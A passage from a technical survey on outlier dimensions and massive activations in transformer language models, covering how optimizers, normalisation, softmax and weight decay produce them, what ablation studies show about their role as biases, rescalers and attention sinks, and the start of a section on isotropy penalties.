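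This dependence doesn't by itself imply outliers, but training the same model with both optimizers tests for them directly. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why such comparisons use small models.

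Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a similar comparison on a GPT-2-type model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.2 with plain SGD. After training eight times as long, the model with momentum had a lower perplexity than the Adam model, 25.3 against 26.6, which suggests that it didn't lack outliers just because it had learned less. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.) They also tried RMSProp, which divides by the root of the average squared gradient but doesn't average the gradient. Its kurtosis was 70, so the division alone is enough to produce outliers.

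Adam's division of the average gradient by the root of the average squared gradient could also explain how particular coordinates become large. If a weight's gradient is 0.0001 at every step, both quantities are 0.0001, so Adam moves the weight by the full learning rate. Adam would move a weight with a constant gradient of 1 equally fast, whereas SGD would move the first weight 10,000 times more slowly than the second. A small but persistent gradient can therefore produce very large weights. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models were connected to the outlier coordinates.

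If this account is right, weakening the division should reduce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ made outliers smaller, as did lowering the learning rate. For a constant gradient of $10^{-6}$, this increase in $\epsilon$ cuts the step from 99 per cent of the learning rate to 9 per cent. In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the larger $\epsilon$ also slowed training considerably.

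### Training without outliers

SGD is too slow for large language models, so researchers have looked for faster methods that don't produce outliers. They usually do this for efficiency, since outliers make it hard to store activations in 4 or 8 bits. Three of the optimizers they have tried avoid Adam's dependence on the axes in different ways.

- OrthoAdam, from Kaul and colleagues, rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix $Q$, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Adam still has preferred axes, but they are no longer the axes of the weights.
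- SOAP also runs Adam in rotated coordinates. It derives them from the gradients and updates them during training, so they turn with the model if the model rotates.
- Muon doesn't scale weights individually at all. It writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, and it uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the step. Rotating the residual stream turns the gradient of an output matrix into $QU\Sigma V^\top$ and the step into $QUV^\top$, which is the old step rotated.

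He and colleagues also changed the architecture. Their Outlier Protected block has no LayerNorm or RMSNorm before its attention and MLP parts. It multiplies each part's output by a factor below one before adding it to the residual stream, and it usually normalises only the queries and keys, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large.

The largest test is in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), where Park, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with three changes. They used Muon for the weight matrices inside the layers and kept Adam for the embeddings. They replaced the usual RMSNorm with a single-scale version. They also added a learned square matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembedding, to spread any outliers from those layers over many coordinates. After training,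 these two matrices can be multiplied into the embedding and unembedding matrices, which leaves a standard architecture.

| Change | Parameters | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum instead of Adam (Kaul and colleagues) | 130 million | 140 → 5.0 | 26.6 → 25.3 | 8 times as many steps |
| OrthoAdam and a modified softmax (Kaul and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 352 → 3.0 | 13.4 → 13.3 | same number of steps, with two extra rotations in each |
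| SOAP instead of AdamW (He and colleagues) | 125 million | 61 → 5.1 | 15.4 → 14.8 | faster progress per step, but more work in each |
| Outlier Protected block (He and colleagues) | 7 billion | over 600 → under 10 | about equal loss | same number of steps |
| Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (Park and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 1,819 → 0.04 | 11.4 → 11.2 | 98% of Adam's tokens per second |

The kurtosis figures are comparable only within a row because the papers measured kurtosis differently. Kaul and colleagues measured it across the coordinates of each token's vector, and the OrthoAdam row leaves out the first token. The measure used by He and colleagues has a minimum of 1 because they first computed the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens. Park and colleagues reported excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian. Their row compares models trained on 100 billion tokens, but kurtosis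 also stayed near zero in their trillion-token run.

None of the altered models in the table predicts text appreciably worse than its counterpart, so outliers aren't necessary for good performance, at least at these sizes. Memory use is a greater obstacle for some methods. Park and colleagues estimated that SOAP needs almost three times as much memory as Adam, whereas Muon needs a third less than Adam.

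### Why replacing Adam isn't enough

Outlier-Safe Pre-Training tested its changes in different combinations, and the results complicate the case that Adam causes outlier dimensions. When Park and colleagues switched to Muon but kept Adam for the embeddings, excess kurtosis fell only from 1,819 to 1,575. Training the embeddings with Muon as well brought it down to 361, which is still very high. With Adam back on the embeddings, adding one of the two architectural changes brought it to 67 or 703, depending on which one they added. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with both architectural changes.

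The learned scales in ordinary RMSNorm are one likely cause of outlier dimensions. They multiply each coordinate separately, so the gradient of a weight applied to coordinate $i$ contains the scale $\gamma_i$ as a factor. If the scales differ, these gradients differ in size, which breaks the symmetry between coordinates even when the optimizer would otherwise preserve it.

Experiments by Kaul and colleagues support this. In their 130-million-parameter model, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with single-scale normalisation but 381 with one scale per coordinate. Yet single-scale normalisation didn't remove the outliers from models trained with Adam, in their experiments or in those of Elhage and colleagues. Outliers can therefore arise if either the optimizer or the normalisation depends on the coordinates, and removing only one of these dependences may achieve little.

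But Adam doesn't always produce large outliers. The Outlier Protected models in the table were trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and had only small ones. In ordinary models, the normalisation before each block removes the vector's length, so a very large coordinate does little harm to the next block's computation as long as the vector's direction stays useful. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers arise from combining this kind of normalisation with an optimizer that scales each weight separately. The Outlier Protected models fit that view because they lack this normalisation, but their blocks also shrink the layers' outputs, which reduced outliers in the experiments even with ordinary LayerNorm.

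He and colleagues also show how outlier dimensions relate to the high average cosine between tokens. If all token vectors have length $\sqrt d$, their identity becomes

$$\frac{\kappa}{d} + \frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(x, y)\big],$$

where $\kappa$ is their version of kurtosis, $C_{ij}$ is the average of $x_i x_j$ over tokens, and the right-hand side is the average squared cosine over pairs of tokens. Rotating the representations only changes how this total divides between large single coordinates, which raise $\kappa$, and relations between different coordinates.

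In the earlier example with one coordinate fixed at 100, the average squared cosine is 0.83. Nearly all of it comes from $\kappa/d$, since $\kappa$ is about 827 and $d$ is 1,000. After a random rotation, $\kappa$ is about 2.7, so $\kappa/d$ contributes about 0.003. Similar token vectors therefore make extreme outlier dimensions possible but don't require them.

Kurtosis and the correlation between different tokens rose together during the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model with Adam. The layer with the largest kurtosis, above 1,000, also had the highest average correlation, above 0.8. He and colleagues found that this link depends on whether the optimizer scales weights separately, as one would expect if the optimizer causes the alignment.

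### Softmax and gated feed-forward layers

The softmax in attention may explain why the values become so large. It makes each head's weights sum to one, so even a head with nothing relevant to attend to has to put its weight on some token. That is usually an uninformative token, often the first in the text (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink in Transformers*). To suppress all the other tokens, the model needs large differences between attention scores, and large activations are one way to produce them.

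Kaul and colleagues tested this by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$\text{softmax-1}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights can now sum to less than one, so a head can attend to almost nothing. They trained two types of 130-million-parameter model with and without this change, using either Adam or OrthoAdam. The table gives the kurtosis, averaged over layers.

| Model and tokens | Adam | Adam, softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 |
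|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, first token | 515 | 175 | 446 | 10 |
| GPT-2 type, other tokens | 142 | 144 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama type, first token | 435 | 208 | 436 | 4 |
| Llama type, other tokens | 170 | 181 | 170 | 7 |

In the GPT-2-type model, softmax-1 reduced only the outliers at the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly reduced those at the other tokens. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are separate. The Llama-type results don't fit this well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until they also changed the softmax. Both changes were needed to bring the kurtosis close to 3.

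It is also unclear why OrthoAdam has to be combined with softmax-1. Softmax can't single out a residual coordinate, so a kurtosis of several hundred in models trained with OrthoAdam but without softmax-1 means that some other dependence on the axes remained, which the experiments don't identify.

Park and colleagues kept the ordinary softmax, and their model still had no outliers. It continued to concentrate attention on the first tokens, but the large values in the queries and keys behind this pattern were spread over many coordinates. Softmax may therefore create a use for large activations, but it doesn't force them into a few coordinates. Models without softmax attention can also have extreme values. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with gated linear attention, which replaces softmax with learned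 gates that control how quickly past information fades. Its tails were lighter overall than a softmax model's, but the inputs to some gates reached magnitudes of 350.

Dong and colleagues also examined SwiGLU, the feed-forward layer in many recent models. It multiplies two functions of the same input:

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = (x W_{\text{up}}) \odot \text{Swish}(x W_{\text{gate}})$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication neuron by neuron. Swish returns large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps very negative ones to almost zero. If a neuron's columns in the two matrices point the same way, the output for a large positive input is proportional to the input's square. Doubling the input then quadruples the output, whereas it would only double the output of a ReLU neuron. In their runs, the columns became steadily more aligned during training, more so in the softmax model. Gated layers therefore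 amplify values that are already large. Since SwiGLU treats the residual stream the same way after any rotation, it adds to the size of outliers but doesn't explain their position.

### How outliers grow during training

Which coordinates become outliers appears to depend partly on chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared models that differed only in their random seed. In a 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was number 207 with one seed and number 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia-410m, an open 410-million-parameter model, had no coordinate in common among their top three. This is expected if the coordinates start out equivalent and small random differences then grow.

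The coordinates that hold the largest values become fixed early in training. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed after about 5,000 of the 40,000 steps. In one Pythia-410m run, the final top three coordinates were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Dong and colleagues likewise found that large values moved between coordinates during the first few thousand steps and later stayed on a small fixed set.

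Outliers can continue to develop long after their positions are fixed. In the Pythia-410m run, the top three coordinates of the vector at the most-attended token accounted for 55 per cent of its squared length at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at step 143,000, mostly because the other coordinates shrank. A rising ratio of the largest coordinate to the typical one therefore doesn't prove that an outlier is growing, since the ratio can rise even while the largest value falls.

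McClendon and colleagues also measured how Adam maintains these coordinates. AdamW applies weight decay, which means that it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\, \theta_t\right)$$

The weights that write to one residual coordinate grow in length if the gradient term lengthens them by a larger fraction than the decay coefficient $\lambda$ removes. In Pythia, $\lambda$ was 0.01, and the raw gradients of the large coordinates would have supplied only about 0.0001, much too little to offset weight decay. After Adam's division, the fraction was above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near zero for random ones. However, the measurement didn't distinguish the coordinates that stayed large from those that later collapsed.

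In the paper's experiments, weight decay limited and reversed growth, although the subtitle mentions "weight-decay-driven growth". McClendon and colleagues took the 51-million-parameter model near the peak of its activations and continued training with and without decay. The typical size of the coordinates kept rising without decay, but with it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent with the usual falling learning rate. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off when the learning rate was constant.

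Stronger decay also lowered the peak of the largest activation, roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. A simple balance would produce this relation. If the push from Adam along $w$ weakens as $c/\lVert w \rVert$ for some constant $c$, then

$$\frac{d\lVert w\rVert}{dt} = \eta\left(\frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert} - \lambda \lVert w\rVert\right),$$

and growth stops at $\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$. Quadrupling the decay halves the peak, and without decay the growth never stops, which agrees with the run at $\lambda = 0$. The balance doesn't explain the decline after the peak. At the normal setting, the weights kept growing while the activation they produced became smaller.

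Weight decay may still promote outliers indirectly, by aligning SwiGLU's two weight matrices. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which prolonged training with decay caused this alignment. They observed the alignment themselves but didn't compare runs with and without decay. Decay's net effect on a large SwiGLU model could therefore differ from its effect on the small models McClendon and colleagues studied.

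Longer training seems to make outliers worse in some models. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) compared three image encoders and found larger outliers in those trained more extensively. The largest singular value of the weights in one feed-forward layer was 3.1 in CLIP, 4.9 in SigLIP and 10.8 in SigLIP2. These encoders also differ in their data and training objectives, so duration may not be the only cause. Fine-tuning an AdamW-trained model with Muon did little to remove its outliers, so the optimizer seems to matter most while outliers are forming.

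### Optimizers in current open models

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, but some of the largest open models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5 according to NVIDIA, now use Muon. Its main attraction is speed. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon reached a given loss in less time than AdamW in models with up to 4 billion parameters. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) reports that Muon also outperformed AdamW at 6.4 billion parameters.

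Models trained with Muon may still have outliers. In the usual set-up, which *MuonIO* (2026) takes as its baseline, AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation scales. In the 6.4-billion-parameter model, Muon trained only 1.6 billion parameters. This set-up resembles the variant in which Park and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of 1,575. Unless its developers also changed the normalisation and the treatment of the embeddings, a Muon-trained model may have outliers nearly as large as those of a model trained entirely with Adam.

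## What outlier dimensions do in a trained model

A trained model may rely on its outlier dimensions even if good models don't need them. Researchers test for reliance by removing the dimensions from the finished model and measuring how much worse it performs. Testing whether good models need outliers requires training a model that can't form them, or has less use for them, and checking whether it predicts text equally well. The two tests can disagree because later layers adapt during training to whatever the earlier layers produce. Removing a value that those layers adapted to can make a finished model fail, even if a model trained without that value works well.

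### Removing outliers from finished models

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) removed outliers from BERT and several related models. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned scales and offsets largely set the typical size of each output coordinate. In BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381 had unusually large scales and offsets in at least half of the layers. Kovaleva and colleagues set these parameters to zero in all 12 layers, which changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The loss on predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 when they removed two random coordinates instead. In the related model RoBERTa, removing the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

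The damage was greatest when the researchers removed the same coordinate in every layer. When they instead removed the same number of parameters by taking the largest offsets wherever they occurred in BERT, together with the matching scales, the loss rose only to 3.42, so size alone doesn't explain the damage.

The timing of the removal matters even more. Removing both outliers after fine-tuning BERT cut accuracy by 28 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and cut the score on a sentence similarity test by 44 points. But when the researchers removed the outliers before fine-tuning, the scores on all the tasks fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, because fine-tuning let the remaining coordinates take over the outliers' role.

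### Outliers and common words

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) that the size of BERT's outliers correlates with how often the current token occurs in the training data and how much attention it receives from all the other tokens. Without the outliers, the layer 10 heads that the researchers examined no longer focused on separators and punctuation.

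To test whether token frequency causes outliers, three smaller BERT models were trained on differently prepared text. In the first model's text, a separator token followed every sentence, and removing the most damaging outlier lowered accuracy on the sentence-inference task from 79.6 to 66.9 per cent. In the second, rare tokens replaced many common ones. Removing either outlier then lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, but the altered text also made the full model less accurate, at 76.8 per cent. In the third, the separator was about ten times rarer, and removing the most damaging outlier had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 79.2 to 47.4 per cent.

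These results suggest that token frequency influences outliers, but not in a simple way. It also can't be the only cause, because Puccetti and colleagues found damaging outliers in an image transformer, whose inputs are patches of pixels instead of words from a vocabulary.

The clearest link to frequency is in the last layer of newer models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1 per cent for at least half of the inputs. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. Most of these outliers weren't outliers in earlier layers.

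In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero reduced next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while removing 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. Over 50,000 texts, the model predicted 11,116 different tokens without the outliers, compared with 7,504 before. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers and set everything else to zero, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for about three texts in ten.

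The mechanism follows from how the unembedding matrix computes scores. If $O$ is the set of outlier coordinates, the score of token $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{i \in O} w_{v,i}\, h_i + \sum_{i \notin O} w_{v,i}\, h_i,$$

where $h$ is the final representation and $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Because the outliers have nearly the same values for most inputs, the first sum is close to a fixed bonus for each token. Common words have unembedding rows that make this bonus large.

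The outliers add this bonus even when a common word would be wrong. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", the 36 outliers added about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token that gets no bonus. The model chose "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates outweighed this advantage. The outliers therefore supply a default guess based on word frequency, and the rest of the vector adjusts that guess to the context.

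Pythia learned to favour common words before it had these outliers. After 500 training steps, it had only one outlier and predicted few different tokens, mostly common ones. Many outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them became increasingly harmful after that.

Macocco and colleagues found that last-layer outliers work this way in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores nearly cancelled out, and removing them lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In StableLM-12B, removing them greatly harmed performance but made the predictions less varied.

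BERT also responds to ablation in the opposite way from Pythia. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicts common words more often without its outliers. This may be because they removed the outliers from every layer, which would also damage BERT's processing of context. A model that can't use the context may fall back on common words.

### Massive activations as biases

The massive activations in the middle layers affect predictions less directly. A representation typically contains fewer than ten of them, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that their values hardly depend on the text, and that setting even the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. They concluded that the activations act as biases, meaning constants that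 the model adds regardless of its input. Vemula reported in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) that supplying such constants explicitly, as learned keys and values in the attention blocks, removed the massive activations in small GPT-2 models.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how these constants arise. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP in the 7th of 36 layers writes the extreme values into the residual stream. They stay there because later layers add comparatively little to the same coordinates. The MLPs in the last two layers then cancel them by writing values of opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that massive activations first appear in a single early layer in several model families.

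The MLP that creates them responds to one particular direction $s$ in its input. For each affected coordinate $k$, its output is approximately

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\, (s \cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is very large. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token triggers this response because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, which turns the attention block into a fixed linear map that pushes the vector towards $s$. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Few of these tokens did so at later positions.

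Normalisation then makes the vectors of the affected tokens almost identical. A few huge coordinates account for nearly all of each vector's length, so dividing by the length leaves those coordinates in fixed proportions and shrinks the others almost to zero. A given head therefore computes nearly the same key for the first token of any text. Many heads attend to this key by default, which makes the first token an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content.

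An attention sink lets a head reduce its output. If token 0 is the sink, $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$, and $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes, the head's output is

$$o = \frac{e^{s_0} v_0 + \sum_{j \geq 1} e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{j \geq 1} e^{s_j}}.$$

The sink's vector $v_0$ is short, so raising $s_0$ barely changes the numerator but enlarges the denominator, which shrinks the contributions of all other tokens. If the sink takes 90 per cent of the weight, the other tokens contribute a tenth of what they would without it.

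Some interventions suggest that massive activations cause the attention sinks in certain trained models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) clamped three massive-activation coordinates in Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared. GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, produced their sinks in another way. Shi and colleagues tried a milder intervention on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking some coordinates of the massive-activation token just before attention. This weakened the sink without removing it, and scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

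### How one large coordinate shrinks the others

Residual sinks are the outlier dimensions that are large at nearly every token, so they can't mark the first token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that their role is to rescale the other coordinates. Residual sinks are separate from massive activations, since OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has the former but not the latter. Its architecture includes learned attention sinks.

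The proposed mechanism depends on RMSNorm's division by the root mean square. Take the earlier example of a vector with 1,000 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the other 999 with a standard deviation of 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2 + 999}{1000}} \approx 3.32.$$

After division by the root mean square, the large coordinate is 30.2 and the others have a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with about 1 if there were no outlier. If the outlier doubles to 200 before division, the root mean square becomes 6.40. The outlier's value after division then rises only from 30.2 to 31.2, but the standard deviation of the others falls to 0.16. Changing the size of the outlier therefore mainly rescales the other coordinates.

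The learned scales that follow the division support this account. In one of the models, coordinate 304 was a residual sink, and its scale was as low as 0.004, while most scales were close to 1. At that setting, a value of 30.2 becomes 0.12. The next block therefore receives almost nothing of the outlier itself, only its effect on the other coordinates. Qiu and colleagues express this as a bound. If the outlier accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, and its scale is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest scale $\gamma_{\max}$, the root mean square of the output is at most

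$$\gamma_{\max} \sqrt{1 - r^2 + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

In the example, $r^2$ is 0.91, which gives 0.30 when $\gamma_{\max}$ is 1.

Qiu and colleagues don't explain why models benefit from this rescaling. If an outlier only shrank every token by the same factor, the next weight matrix could do that instead. But even a constant outlier can preserve differences in scale between tokens. Suppose the ordinary coordinates of a 1,000-dimensional vector have a standard deviation of 1 at one token and 2 at another. RMSNorm alone would make them equal. With a constant outlier of 100, they become 0.30 and 0.53, so most of the difference remains. An outlier may therefore let a model keep information about length that normalisation would otherwise erase.

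Outliers may also help training. McClendon and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) suggesting that massive activations weaken the gradients that reach the first token. The same calculation shows how, because the gradient of an ordinary coordinate is also divided by 3.32 on the backward pass.

The calculation also explains why ablation is so destructive. In the example, setting the outlier to zero makes the other 999 coordinates more than three times as large in the next block's input, a size that was rare in training. A large loss after ablation therefore doesn't show that the outlier carried much information. Removing outliers from the last layer, as Macocco and colleagues did, avoids this problem because no further normalisation follows.

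### Training models without large outliers

To test whether models need this rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each. Some used gated attention, which multiplies each attention output by a learned, input-dependent factor between 0 and 1. Heads can then reduce their output directly, so they have less need for attention sinks.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
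|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 or 10 | – | training failed |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping every value in the residual stream at 100 or 10 made training fail in the ordinary transformer. With gated attention, clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the ordinary model's dependence on extreme values therefore seems to come from attention.

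Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

With Dynamic Tanh, a large value in one coordinate can no longer shrink the others, and the largest activation fell to 73. But the loss was 0.252 higher than the ordinary transformer's, which makes the perplexity about 29 per cent higher. Qiu and colleagues give the increase as 0.259, which is the difference from the gated-attention model. Adding gates to the attention and after each Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss to 1.969.

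PreAffine keeps RMSNorm but first multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The model can then enlarge a coordinate just before normalisation instead of keeping it large in the residual stream. In one model, the factor for one coordinate reached 7.19, while that coordinate's scale after normalisation was only 0.06. The outlier had partly moved from the activations into the weights and still rescaled the other coordinates.

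GatedNorm makes the rescaling explicit. It adds a small network after RMSNorm that computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate:

$$y = \text{RMSNorm}(x), \qquad y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\, y)\big) \odot y.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. GatedNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. In a model with 24 billion parameters, it also raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8.

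These gains probably come from adjusting each coordinate separately, since removing outliers alone doesn't produce them. Qiu and colleagues also tried a version with a single factor for the whole vector, which is closer to what an outlier does. It reduced residual sinks about as much as the per-coordinate version but performed close to the baseline. This supports the rescaling account, because one adjustable factor was enough to replace the sinks.

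### Do good models need massive activations?

Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Dynamic Tanh. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and recorded the share of attention sinks (the sink ratio) and the largest activation.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
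| Extra RMSNorm, with query-key normalisation | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Dynamic Tanh removed most of the extreme values without raising perplexity. The learning rate may explain why this conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues used a base rate of 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043, but Dynamic Tanh worked only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. If outliers make training stable at high learning rates, removing them would do little harm in the first study and much more in the second. But the studies also differ in model size and data, and neither tested this explanation directly.

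The table also shows that attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately. The model with Dynamic Tanh had small activations but more sinks than usual. When Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions that had at least about a thousand tokens of context, the largest activation grew tenfold while the sinks became much rarer. They infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. They think massive activations are a by-product of standard normalisation, and that models use them but don't require them.

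Vemula argues for the opposite view, that massive activations serve a purpose. One theory is that they arise because the residual stream is both a workspace and the source of the final answer. To test it, Vemula built models with two streams, called Ledger Residuals. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$. A second stream $C$ collects the answer, and the unembedding reads only from it:

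$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell),$$

where $c_\ell$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map. If the theory were right, $C$ should have no outlier. But in a model with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate of $C$ was still 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in an ordinary transformer. It was also more than three times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to $C$ made this concentration more pronounced.

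The experiment counts against the two-roles theory, but it doesn't establish Vemula's conclusion that the model rebuilds the outlier because the outlier is necessary. A simpler explanation is that the model copies it from $D$ to $C$. $C$ is a sum of mapped versions of $D$, and $P$ starts out as the identity, so an outlier in $D$ will tend to reappear in $C$ on the same coordinate. Both streams did have their outlier on coordinate 22.

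The comparison models in the same experiment suggest that it isn't. Vemula also trained an ordinary transformer with query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys before computing attention scores. This reduced the largest coordinate from 28 to 7 times the median, and at the first token that coordinate was only about an eighth of its average size. All the 290-million-parameter models had similar perplexity (55.4 to 57.7). Sun and colleagues likewise got their smallest activations with query-key normalisation. But Vemula trained only small models, once per configuration. Also, in the transformer without this normalisation, the outlier was about as large at the first token as on average, so it resembled a residual sink more than a massive activation.

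The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a model may require some way to reduce attention outputs and rescale its representations without requiring a few huge coordinates to do it. RMSNorm without a separate scale for each coordinate divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, so a large component along any direction shrinks the rest as much as one along an axis. Park and colleagues' outlier-free models still had attention sinks, which is consistent with this. Low kurtosis in such a model doesn't rule out a dominant direction that performs the same function.

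### How much outliers reveal about the text

A coordinate with the same value at every token carries no information about the text, however large that value is. Residual sinks and the last-layer outliers come close to this, since their values depend little on the input. A massive activation mostly indicates that a token is the first one or a delimiter. These outliers affect how the model processes other information, through rescaling, fixed biases and a preference for common words, and none of these roles requires them to represent what a passage is about.

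Some outliers do vary with the input. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested single coordinates of sentence vectors in models adapted to classification tasks. The researchers learned a threshold for each coordinate and used that coordinate alone to choose the answer. Coordinates with higher variance generally performed better. On the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's fifth-largest outlier came within 0.6 per cent of the full model's performance, while the largest was 22 per cent worse.

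This may reflect fine-tuning more than the original model. Training on a task with two possible answers tends to separate the representations along the line between them, so the answer can become a major source of variance. Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT learns such tasks almost as well without its outliers, which suggests that the answer needn't be stored in those dimensions.

When analysing a pretrained model's vectors, researchers can therefore probably leave out constant outliers without losing much information about the text. But removing the same coordinates while the model is running changes the size of every other coordinate in the next block's input.

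## Training penalties that push representations toward isotropy

Changing the optimizer or the architecture makes representations more even only as a side effect. A more direct method is to add a penalty for unevenness to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, such as the next-token prediction loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $P$. A negative $\lambda$ rewards unevenness instead. Different penalties target different senses of isotropy, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether isotropy helps.

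### Cosine and contrastive penalties

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed the cosine penalty, or CosReg, along with the rare-token explanation of anisotropy. They applied it to the word embeddings. If $\hat w_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ scaled to length one, and there are $N$ words, the penalty is

$$P_{\cos} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat w_i\Big\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

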